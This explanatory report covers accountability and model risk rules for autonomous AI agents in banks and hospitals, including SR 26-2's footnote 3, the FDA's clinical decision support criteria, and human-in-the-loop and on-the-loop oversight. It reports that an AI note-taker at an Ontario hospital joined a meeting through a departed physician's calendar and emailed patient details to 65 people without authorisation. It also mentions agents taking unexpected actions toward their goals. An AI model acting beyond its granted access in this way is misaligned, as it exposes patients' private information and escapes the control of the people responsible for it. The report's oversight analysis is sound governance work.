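# Autonomous AI in banking and healthcare operations: model risk management and accountability for automated decisions

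## Advice, decision and action in banks and hospitals

Banks and hospitals make many small judgements about individuals, such as whether to lend to an applicant, whether a payment looks like fraud, or whether a patient may have another three months of a drug. Software has informed these judgements for decades. Lenders buy credit scores, and hospital record systems warn physicians who order two drugs that interact badly. Much of the law on such software assumes that a person reads the output and then decides. This is less often true now that AI systems can operate other software. A bank can connect one directly to its payment system, and a clinic can connect one to the pharmacy.

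In June 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. In a passage quoted by CIO Dive, Mills wrote that as AI "moves from recommending to acting", the risk shifts from harm inside one firm towards harm across the whole system.

### One credit score, put to different uses

A credit score, in the US usually a number between 300 and 850, estimates from a person's borrowing record how likely they are to repay. Suppose an applicant scores 648. At one bank, a loan officer reads the score, sees that the missed payments behind it date from a long illness, and lends anyway. Another bank uses the same formula and gets the same score, but its application system refuses everyone below 660 and nobody opens the file. The loan officer treated the score as advice and weighed it along with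 the rest of the file. At the second bank the score became a decision, because the cut-off fixed the outcome of the case.

A credit committee chose the cut-off of 660, perhaps a year earlier, and so decided about a whole class of applicants. Nobody at the bank assessed this applicant individually, and nobody can say from memory why this applicant in particular was a bad risk.

An action is the change in the outside world that follows a decision. A decision recorded in a bank's database has no effect until the bank sends the refusal letter or releases the money. The interval between decision and action gives someone a chance to catch a mistake, but automation can shrink it to a fraction of a second. After the action, the mistake has to be undone, which is harder and sometimes impossible.

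A system is in *advisory use* when its output informs a person who decides and acts, and in *autonomous use* when its output takes effect without a person approving that case. These terms describe how an organization uses the software, so a bank can move a system from advisory to autonomous use by changing one setting. The distinction also blurs in practice when, for example, a loan officer approves every applicant who scores above 660 and refuses everyone below, as an automated cut-off would.

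### Agents, and the people in or on the loop

A cut-off applies one fixed rule, whereas an *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools to change things outside itself. Tools are software functions such as "send this payment" or "place this order". *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, similarly defines agentic AI systems as those that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". An agent typically receives a goal and a set of tools, calls one tool (to look up an account, say) and uses the result to choose the next call. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or hands the matter to a person.

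An agent's steps therefore depend on what it finds as it works, so the bank cannot list every possible sequence beforehand. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns bankers about agents that take an unexpected action to pursue the goal they were given. Staff may find such an action hard to spot in real time, and the problems can compound as the agent continues.

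An AI system that performs well on single tasks can disappoint on a long one because errors compound across steps. *Agentic AI's generation gap*, from Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking, quotes a calculation in which ten agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time. The chance that the whole chain is right is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step catches an earlier one, so a well-built chain with checks should do better.

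Being an agent and acting autonomously are separate properties. The credit cut-off is a very simple rule in autonomous use, while an agent that prepares a payment and then waits for a clerk's approval does not act on its own authority at all. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued on 4 November, draws the practical consequence. A simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions, it suggests, could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. (The framework speaks of "super intelligence" throughout, a term it takes from a recent executive order and applies to what everyone else calls AI.)

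The same framework, as summarized in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches the system at work and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who reads yesterday's log of released payments has authority over the system but lacks the practical ability to intervene, because those payments have already gone out.

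High volume pushes institutions from having a person review every case towards having a human on the loop. If each review takes three minutes, one person can review 160 cases in an eight-hour day, so a bank with 10,000 alerts a day needs 63 reviewers. With a human on the loop, the bank needs far fewer, but most cases go through without anyone seeing them.

### Two test cases

In case A, a bank's AI agent monitors payments and can freeze an account or release a transfer. An alert arrives about a $9,000 transfer to a new payee. The agent looks up the customer's past payments, checks the device that sent the instruction, and then acts. If it freezes the account by mistake, an honest customer can't pay rent or use their wages, though the bank can lift the freeze. A thief who receives a wrongly released transfer may move the money on within minutes.

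In case B, a system renews a patient's prescription, as Utah has allowed in a pilot. A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for six years asks for another 90 days' supply. The system checks the record, asks the patient about side effects and new medicines, and either sends the order to the pharmacy or passes the request to a clinician. A mistaken renewal may keep the patient on a drug that their failing kidneys can no longer handle, while a mistaken refusal leaves them without tablets. The pharmacy can cancel an order until the patient collects it, but a dose can't be taken back once the patient has swallowed it.

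| | Advice | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | An officer reads a score of 648 | A cut-off of 660 rules the applicant out | The bank sends the refusal |
| Case A: payments | An analyst reads an alert | The agent's output settles that the transfer is suspect | The account locks |
| Case B: prescriptions | A physician reads a suggestion to renew | The system's output settles that the patient qualifies | The order reaches the pharmacy |

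### Four questions about accountability

Accountability for an automated decision involves four questions, which may have different answers: who was entitled to authorise the action, who must explain it, who pays for the harm, and who can stop or reverse it.

Suppose the agent in case A freezes a small building firm's account on a Friday afternoon, and the firm can't pay its wages. Someone at the bank, perhaps the head of fraud, gave the agent permission to freeze accounts, but may not have had the power to delegate that much. When the owner calls, someone has to explain the freeze, which requires a record of what the agent looked up and did. The bank, its software supplier, the firm or the workers will have to pay the workers' overdraft charges. The account stays frozen until Monday unless someone on duty can unfreeze it.

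With a human fraud analyst, most of these questions concern one person. The analyst works within a set limit, can explain what looked wrong and can lift the freeze, and the bank is generally responsible for its employee's mistakes. With an agent, the questions may involve a manager who set permissions months ago, a call-centre worker who cannot see the agent's records, a supplier whose contract limits its liability, and an engineer who is off shift.

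An incident at an Ontario hospital shows how easily AI software can act without authorization. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2024 an AI note-taker joined a virtual meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No hacking was involved, because the software still had access even though nobody had given it permission. The hospital could not reliably recall the emails from former colleagues' inboxes.

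In the banking trade press, Cao's *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (2026) similarly advises bankers to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and regulators and found that they disagree about where responsibility should lie. Regulators most often put it primarily on the regulated institution (38%), a view that only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors shared. Firms (35%) and vendors (39%) most often preferred to settle it case by case, which for the building firm's workers would mean finding out who pays only after their wage payments had failed.

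### The authorities

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks and winds up banks that fail. All three send examiners who inspect a bank's records and can press it to change its practices. They often issue guidance together, as they did in April 2026 with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

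These supervisors focus mainly on whether a bank is sound. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, writes federal rules to protect customers, such as those on notices to people refused credit and errors in electronic payments.

Authority over health care is divided differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software. State medical boards license physicians and can suspend or revoke the licence of one who practises badly. Case B does not fit neatly under either, because a product there does work that the law reserves for licensed people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and sets the terms on which private insurers in that programme may refuse to cover care.

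### How far autonomous use has gone

The oldest useful baseline for finance is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which found that 75% of firms already used AI. The Stack reported from the central bank's survey work that only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making, and that most uses were of low materiality, affecting few customers or minor business. A further 55% involved some automated decision-making, often with a person handling the critical or ambiguous cases. These figures predate most current agents, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* notes that the two authorities are working on a new survey.

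By mid-2025 banks were talking a great deal about agents, but Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) judged in *Why agentic is so hard* that the agents were "overpromising and underdelivering". Even banks that had launched agentic tools, such as BNY and Capital One, kept humans in the loop at every step. Executives gave practical reasons: they struggled to understand why agents acted as they did and to connect them to old mainframes.

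Adoption then rose quickly. In the Cambridge survey of April 2026, 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, including 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that had gone further. Fintechs raised the overall figure because they outnumbered traditional institutions in the sample (203 to 149) and more of them reported adoption (57% against 45%). Four of the five most common uses of AI of any kind were back-office work, such as process automation and software engineering. Firms rated their own maturity, and some of the ratings deserve scrutiny because 53% of firms reported high maturity in generative and agentic systems while spending under $100,000 a year on AI.

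Later figures are higher and less consistent. A KPMG survey in June found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). In the same month the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would mean about 58% of firms had autonomous agents, more than double the share that the Cambridge researchers had found past the pilot stage with any kind of agentic AI. Differences in samples and in definitions of an agent probably explain more of the gap than two months of growth. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue in *An agentic bank?* that, without a clear definition, readers should take banks' claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt".

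In July, PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Morgan Stanley planned to begin testing AI assistants later that summer. The assistants would give advice, in the form of reminders and recommendations to the bank's financial advisers. Goldman Sachs was developing agents with the AI company Anthropic for transaction accounting and client vetting, and Citi planned a virtual wealth-management service. CIO Dive reported that BNY already has hundreds of "digital employees" at work, though readers cannot tell from that count how many can act without approval.

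The closest match to case A is in techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), which describes real-time agentic fraud detection in live contact centres and says such deployments "are not pilots". But the detection may still end with an alert to an employee, and techUK, a British trade body, has reason to present its industry as advanced. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators, the Federal Reserve among them, have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

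Hospitals have gone less far, and several of the autumn 2026 reports about them rest on one survey of 250 US health care leaders by Imprivata, a company that sells login and access software. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, gives the survey's most quoted result, that 72% of organisations had AI in place without formal approval from their IT departments. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, gives the more exact wording, that this happens with AI "tools or agents" "at least sometimes", so an unapproved transcription app would count. Pennic also reports that 88% are preparing for autonomous agents, but this figure measures intention. The percentages call for caution because Imprivata profits from worry about access, but unapproved tools do make it harder to establish who authorised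 an action.

According to Brinsa, the agents that hospitals are now rolling out schedule appointments, start requests for insurers' approval of treatment, help manage patient flow and support discharge planning. These are real actions, but they are mostly administrative and far removed from prescribing. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology chiefs from Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere explain which uses they still rule out. The American Medical Association released a governance framework for agentic AI in October. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, attributes this and other industry efforts to the absence of federal regulation.

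## What bank supervisors count as a model

Large US banks keep an inventory of their models, and systems on that list get scrutiny that other software does not. Specialists who did not build the system test it, usually before anyone relies on it, and examiners may ask to see their work. Whether the payments agent in case A belongs on the list depends on a definition that the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in 2011. They rewrote it with the FDIC in April 2026, and the new text does not cover agents.

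### The 2011 guidance

Supervisors had written about testing models before 2011, the OCC as early as May 2000. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was broader because it also covered how banks build, use and govern models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its number among the Fed's supervision and regulation letters. The OCC issued the same guidance as its own bulletin.

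SR 11-7 defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's copy of the letter, *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the inputs could be expert judgements as long as the output was quantitative. A formula that calculates a firm's probability of default from its debts and a loan officer's rating of its managers was therefore a model. A written opinion that the managers are weak fell outside the definition, but a footnote said banks should put such qualitative approaches through "a rigorous control process" too.

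The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Misuse matters as much as error. A credit score that predicts mortgage defaults well can still mislead a bank that uses it for restaurant loans.

The main defence was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. It depended on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on meeting the launch date has the wrong incentive, and one whom the head of lending can ignore has no influence, even if they are a good statistician.

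*Validation* was the organized form of this challenge, and people with no stake in the result generally carried it out. They checked whether the model's design made sense, whether the model kept working as products and customers changed, and how its outputs compared with what later happened. In back-testing, for example, a validator runs the model on a period its developers did not use and checks its forecasts against actual losses. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and keep an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired.

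SR 11-7 was guidance and did not have the force of law, but a bank that wants to open branches or buy a rival has good reason to satisfy its examiners. According to the OCC's April 2026 bulletin, the FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, the OCC built an examiners' handbook around it, and in 2021 the agencies explained how it related to systems for detecting money laundering. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year, apparently because some people thought it did.

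The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby for retail banks, asked the federal government in October 2025 to clarify how model risk guidance applied to AI. It also wanted federal agencies to fill gaps in their staff's knowledge to relieve "ungrounded concerns about AI use".

### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance is short, and several of its changes depend on single words.

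The agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". They added the word "complex" and removed "mathematical". They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet. Software that follows deterministic rules (the same input always gives the same output) is excluded too, provided that no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its design or use.

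*Model risk* now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. The 2011 letter also listed damage to the bank's reputation, which the Fed dropped from its examinations in June 2025. The examples in SR 26-2 are all harms to the bank: financial loss, errors in financial statements, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. If a model wrongly freezes a customer's account and the customer misses a rent payment, that harm counts only if it costs the bank money. Other laws protect the customer, but a validator who follows this definition could pass a model that treats customers badly and loses the bank nothing.

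The agencies then break model risk into parts that a bank can assess:

- *Inherent risk* comes from the model itself: its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- *Exposure* is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
- *Purpose* is what the model is for. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally ranks as riskier than one that does neither.

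Exposure and purpose make up *materiality*, which largely determines how much oversight a model needs. A bank need only identify and monitor an immaterial model and watch for conditions that would make it material. A material model needs "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". Two banks can therefore treat the same formula differently, and supervisors no longer expect a yearly review of every model.

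None of these parts measures whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Suppose a bank that has used a fraud score to rank alerts for its analysts starts using it to freeze accounts automatically. The formula, the payments it covers and its purpose have not changed. The agencies also list "use" as an influence on model risk, and they advise more analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. A careful bank would treat automatic freezing as such an extension, though nothing in the text requires it to.

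The guidance is meant mainly for banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets, and most US banks are far smaller. It covers smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because they do business unusual for a community bank. The threshold does not reflect how much a model can affect a customer. A small bank using a vendor's automated fraud system can freeze an account as quickly as a large bank can.

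Examiners also can't enforce the guidance itself. It sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies had already accepted this limit for all their guidance in 2021 rules, which a footnote cites, but SR 11-7 had no comparable sentence. Under the same footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. That phrase comes from federal banking law, which lets the agencies issue binding orders. An examiner therefore can't object to a missing model inventory alone, and must show that the bank's conduct broke a law or was unsafe or unsound.

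### Footnote 3

In a footnote to the definition, the agencies say that generative AI and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the language models behind chatbots. AI that is neither generative nor agentic stays in scope, so a conventional machine-learning credit score still counts as a model.

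The footnote still leaves banks with some responsibility for tools and systems outside the guidance. A bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". In case A, the bank must decide for itself who approves the agent, how large a payment it may release, what it records and who can switch it off. The agencies provide no list of controls and no test for whether the bank chose well. The 2011 footnote on qualitative approaches was similar, but it called for "rigorous" control rather than "appropriate" controls.

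SR 26-2 does not define "generative" or "agentic", which will cause disputes over borderline systems. A bank might use a language model to read the message attached to a payment and return the probability that the customer is the victim of a scam. The technique is generative, but the output is the kind of quantitative estimate that the main definition describes. Two banks could reasonably classify this system differently, and the one that calls it generative would have no validation guidance to follow.

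### The person at the end of the calculation

Much of the vocabulary of SR 26-2 fits a model that informs somebody. SR 26-2 calls a model's output an "estimate", which changes nothing until someone or something uses it. Harm may come from "decisions made based on model output", which treats the decision as separate from the model. The 2011 letter was more explicit, listing "informing business decisions" among the uses of models.

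The safeguards depend more than the definition does on a person reading the model's output. Users of a model should understand its limits and supplement its output "with complementary analysis and information". Business managers may question a result that surprises them. A loan officer looking at a score of 648 can do all this. But when a program freezes an account a fraction of a second after a payment instruction arrives, nobody has time to question the result first, and the program consults other information only if somebody built it to.

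Automated decisions still fall within the guidance. A "decision" can be a cut-off that a committee set a year ago, and banks have long applied model risk management to scores that approve or refuse credit without human review. The agencies never wrote that a person must decide. They described good practice in terms of what attentive people do with a model's output, but did not specify what should replace those people when they are no longer involved.

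### Case A in three versions

A bank could build the fraud system in case A in at least three ways, each able to freeze the account without anyone's approval.

| Version | What it does with the $9,000 transfer | Status under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Freezes the account if the transfer exceeds $5,000, the payee is new and the device is unfamiliar | Not a model, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the rules |
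| Statistical fraud score | Estimates from past transfers an 87% chance of fraud, and freezes above 80% | A model |
| Language-model agent | Reads the alert, chooses which records to look up, weighs what it finds, then freezes or releases | Out of scope under footnote 3 |

Leaving out the fixed rules makes some sense, because anyone can read the three conditions and work out what the system will do. But if the bank's analysts chose $5,000 by studying which limit had caught the most fraud in past data, statistical theory arguably underlies the design, and the rules might count as a model if they are also complex enough.

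The fraud score clearly fits the definition. A validator can take a thousand past transfers with scores of about 87% and check whether roughly 870 were fraudulent. The estimate can also only be wrong by being too high or too low.

The agent has the most freedom of the three versions. It decides what evidence to gather, and may gather different evidence for two similar transfers. The guidance's main definition of a model fits it badly because its final output is an action. One could argue that a language model is quantitative and statistical enough to qualify, since it calculates a probability for each word it produces, but footnote 3 excludes the agent either way. The guidance therefore covers only the middle version, leaving out the rules as too simple to need it and the agent as too new.

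A real system may well combine the two, with the agent using the fraud score as one of its tools. Only the score would then count as a model. A bank could validate it thoroughly without anyone testing what the agent does with it, such as releasing a payment with a fraud score of 87% because the customer's explanation sounded plausible. The advice on extending a model's use helps somewhat, since an agent is now using a score built for human analysts, but that advice covers only the score.

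### Restraint or gap

The first argument for the exclusion is timing. SR 11-7 stood for fifteen years, whereas the agents that banks were testing in spring 2026 barely existed two years earlier. Detailed expectations for them might have been obsolete before examiners had learned to apply them, and banks would have kept producing the paperwork they required. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the regulators as signalling that AI is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but insists that banks must still confront the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, accepts that federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

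By June, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Anand and colleagues reported that this scrutiny was intensifying by October.

On the other reading, the agencies gave no guidance where banks most needed it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. The percentage is less alarming than it looks, since few firms used generative AI in 2021 and almost any later number of lawsuits would be a large multiple. The point about insurance doesn't depend on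 the growth rate.

The speed at which the technology changes is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests for agents, but a weaker reason to withhold general principles. SR 26-2 consists almost entirely of general principles that would still apply as the technology changes: stating what the system is for, knowing its limits, having independent people challenge it, and monitoring its performance. The exclusion also gives banks little safety, because the exception for unsafe practices still applies. If a bank's agent releases a series of fraudulent payments, the bank may learn which controls counted as appropriate only after the loss, from an examiner judging in hindsight.

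OCC (2026), the news release that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a formal call for public comment, often the first step towards new guidance. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since. The OCC's AI framework for examiners includes a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions", which covers part of what footnote 3 left out.

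State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to examine AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), they warned that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system and urged Congress to regulate the industry quickly. They also asked that federal law preserve state AI rules and let attorneys general enforce the federal ones. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts this appeal with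 the federal banking agencies' exclusion of agentic AI from their guidance that year. The contrast in direction is fair, but the letter concerns the companies that develop AI and barely addresses how a bank should control an agent it has bought. The banking agencies could also revise footnote 3 without Congress.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect on 17 May 2024. The PRA's definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, except that the output may be qualitative. SS1/23 does not mention agents, but a language-model agent that classifies a transfer as suspicious can fit the definition, and no footnote excludes it. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework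 to complex rule-based systems that materially affect business decisions, so parts of it might apply even to the fixed-rules version of case A. The principles apply only to firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models, which leaves out many smaller banks and newer fintechs.

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, widened its definition of a model in *Guideline E-23*, released in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027. The previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates. The new one applies to anything that "processes input data to generate results", as the law firm Deeth Williams Wall points out. When firms objected that this was too broad, OSFI replied in the letter accompanying the guideline that it had left the definition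 "intentionally broad".

In the same exchange, firms asked whether they could exempt harmless uses of generative AI, such as summarizing documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI granted no exemption and told them to rate each model by its risk in context. It added that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". OSFI does not mention agents in these replies, but by that principle the agent in case A will count as a model from May 2027, and as a high-risk one if the bank rates it honestly. OSFI also refused a grace period for validating vendors' updates after they go live, which could be difficult for a bank whose agent runs on another company's language model. Firms may still make exceptions for limited and specific uses.

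Canada's notion of harm is wider too. OSFI's *Backgrounder* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse outcomes" and lists consumer protection among the concerns, so a wrongly frozen account counts even if it costs the bank nothing. But the guideline's description of a model still implies a human reader. Deeth Williams Wall (2026) lists three components of a model under the guideline, and the last presents results in a form "useful and meaningful to business lines and control functions", whereas an agent's result may be a payment order that goes straight to another machine.

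Singapore avoided having to define a model by writing rules for AI instead. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to the entry *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The guidelines cover both the fraud score and the agent, but presumably not fixed rules, because they are not AI.

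*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet the guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on staff and technical capability by 7 October 2028. A bank's board could therefore be answerable for an agent a year before MAS expects the detailed controls on it to be in place. The general guidelines cover agents for now, but MAS, like the US agencies, thinks agents may need their own guidance, and it will consult the industry in 2027 on what to add.

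## When medical software counts as advice to a clinician

US bank supervisors left agents out of their guidance because the technology was new, whereas the law on medical software depends on whether a clinician makes the decision. Software that advises a clinician can be exempt from the FDA's rules for medical devices, but software that replaces the clinician's decision generally can't. The prescription system in case B could fall into either category, depending on whether a clinician makes the decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.

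### The exemption and its four criteria

In US law, a medical device is roughly a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Unlike a drug, it does not work mainly by chemical action. Software can qualify even if it is not part of a machine. The maker may have to show the FDA that a device is safe and effective before selling it, and must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards.

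*Clinical decision support* is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care, such as a warning that two drugs interact. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software must meet all four of the section's criteria to be excluded. The examples in the table come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets those criteria.

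| Criterion | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses a single blood glucose result from the laboratory | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes |
| Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses the result of an authorised lung cancer mutation test, which a clinician types in | Uses the file of genetic variants that a sequencing machine produced |
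| Recommendation: it supports or advises a health care professional | Ranks treatment options for a physician whose patient has atrial fibrillation | Calculates an insulin dose for the patient |
| Review: it lets the professional independently review the basis of its advice | Lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline and shows how the patient matches it | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing what influenced the suggestion |

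The input and information criteria both concern the data the software uses. A physician can interpret a glucose value of 95 but can hardly check a program's interpretation of thousands of sensor readings. Software that analyses a CT scan is therefore a device, but software that works from the radiologist's written report on that scan may be exempt, because a person has already interpreted the image.

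The advice must also go to a health care professional, which the FDA defines as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Pharmacists and nurses count, so software can advise them on the same terms as physicians. Congress also let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, return a type of software to FDA oversight after public comment if that software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

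### A clinician who can check

The review criterion does the most to limit the exemption to advisory use, where Congress in effect let the clinician's judgement replace the FDA's. One purpose of the software must be to enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA recommends that developers supply much of the information clinicians need to make that judgement. Developers should identify the intended users and patients, and the data the software needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results. With each recommendation, the software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing from the record.

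The hypothetical mammogram tool in the table shows how demanding this is. The FDA classes it as a device even though the decision is not urgent and the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and told clinicians what it was for. Clinicians still can't tell which facts the tool considers, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which variables mattered most for a particular patient. A tool that ranks depression treatments also fails, because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify which studies best match the patient. A similar tool for cancer drugs passes because it does both.

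This standard will be hard for language models to meet, because the reasons a model writes out for a recommendation may not be what produced it. A tool that quotes the relevant passage from a guideline gives the clinician something to check, whatever technology found the passage. The FDA does not rule out any method, and it mentions "AI/ML techniques" only in passing, as one approach that a developer might describe.

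The criterion concerns whether a clinician can review the software's advice, even if they don't do so in practice. A physician who receives 80 renewal recommendations a day, each with its reasons attached, and spends ten seconds on each will finish in under 15 minutes, having barely reviewed them. The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as failing the criterion because it accepts that clinicians can't properly review advice on such decisions. A long queue also takes away the time to review, but it does not by itself change the software's status, which depends on what the maker intended.

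### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance replaced the 28 September 2022 version, which the law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes as less detailed.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA said that exempt software should offer options, and that a single specific output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score for a particular disease, failed the recommendation criterion. The agency still holds that a specific output or directive fails, but when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, it now applies *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Such software is still legally a device, but its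 maker can sell it much as if it were not. The FDA could later withdraw this discretion without an act of Congress.

The FDA's examples suggest that the leniency applies broadly. One is software that recommends a single antibiotic for a physician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon. Many infections would respond to more than one antibiotic, so the agency seems to interpret "only one option is clinically appropriate" loosely, and it gives no test for when the phrase applies.

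In 2022, the FDA treated software for time-critical use as failing the recommendation criterion. It now deals with such use mainly under the review criterion. This keeps urgent software from qualifying for the new leniency, which requires software to meet every other criterion. The FDA would not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm that detects sepsis also remains a device.

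The FDA also revised its discussion of *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A clinician may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. In 2022 the agency said the bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list. The 2026 version omits that sentence but keeps the warning that urgency makes the bias worse. The omission fits the new policy on single recommendations, but the FDA cites no new evidence for it, and the only paper it cites on automation bias dates from 2004.

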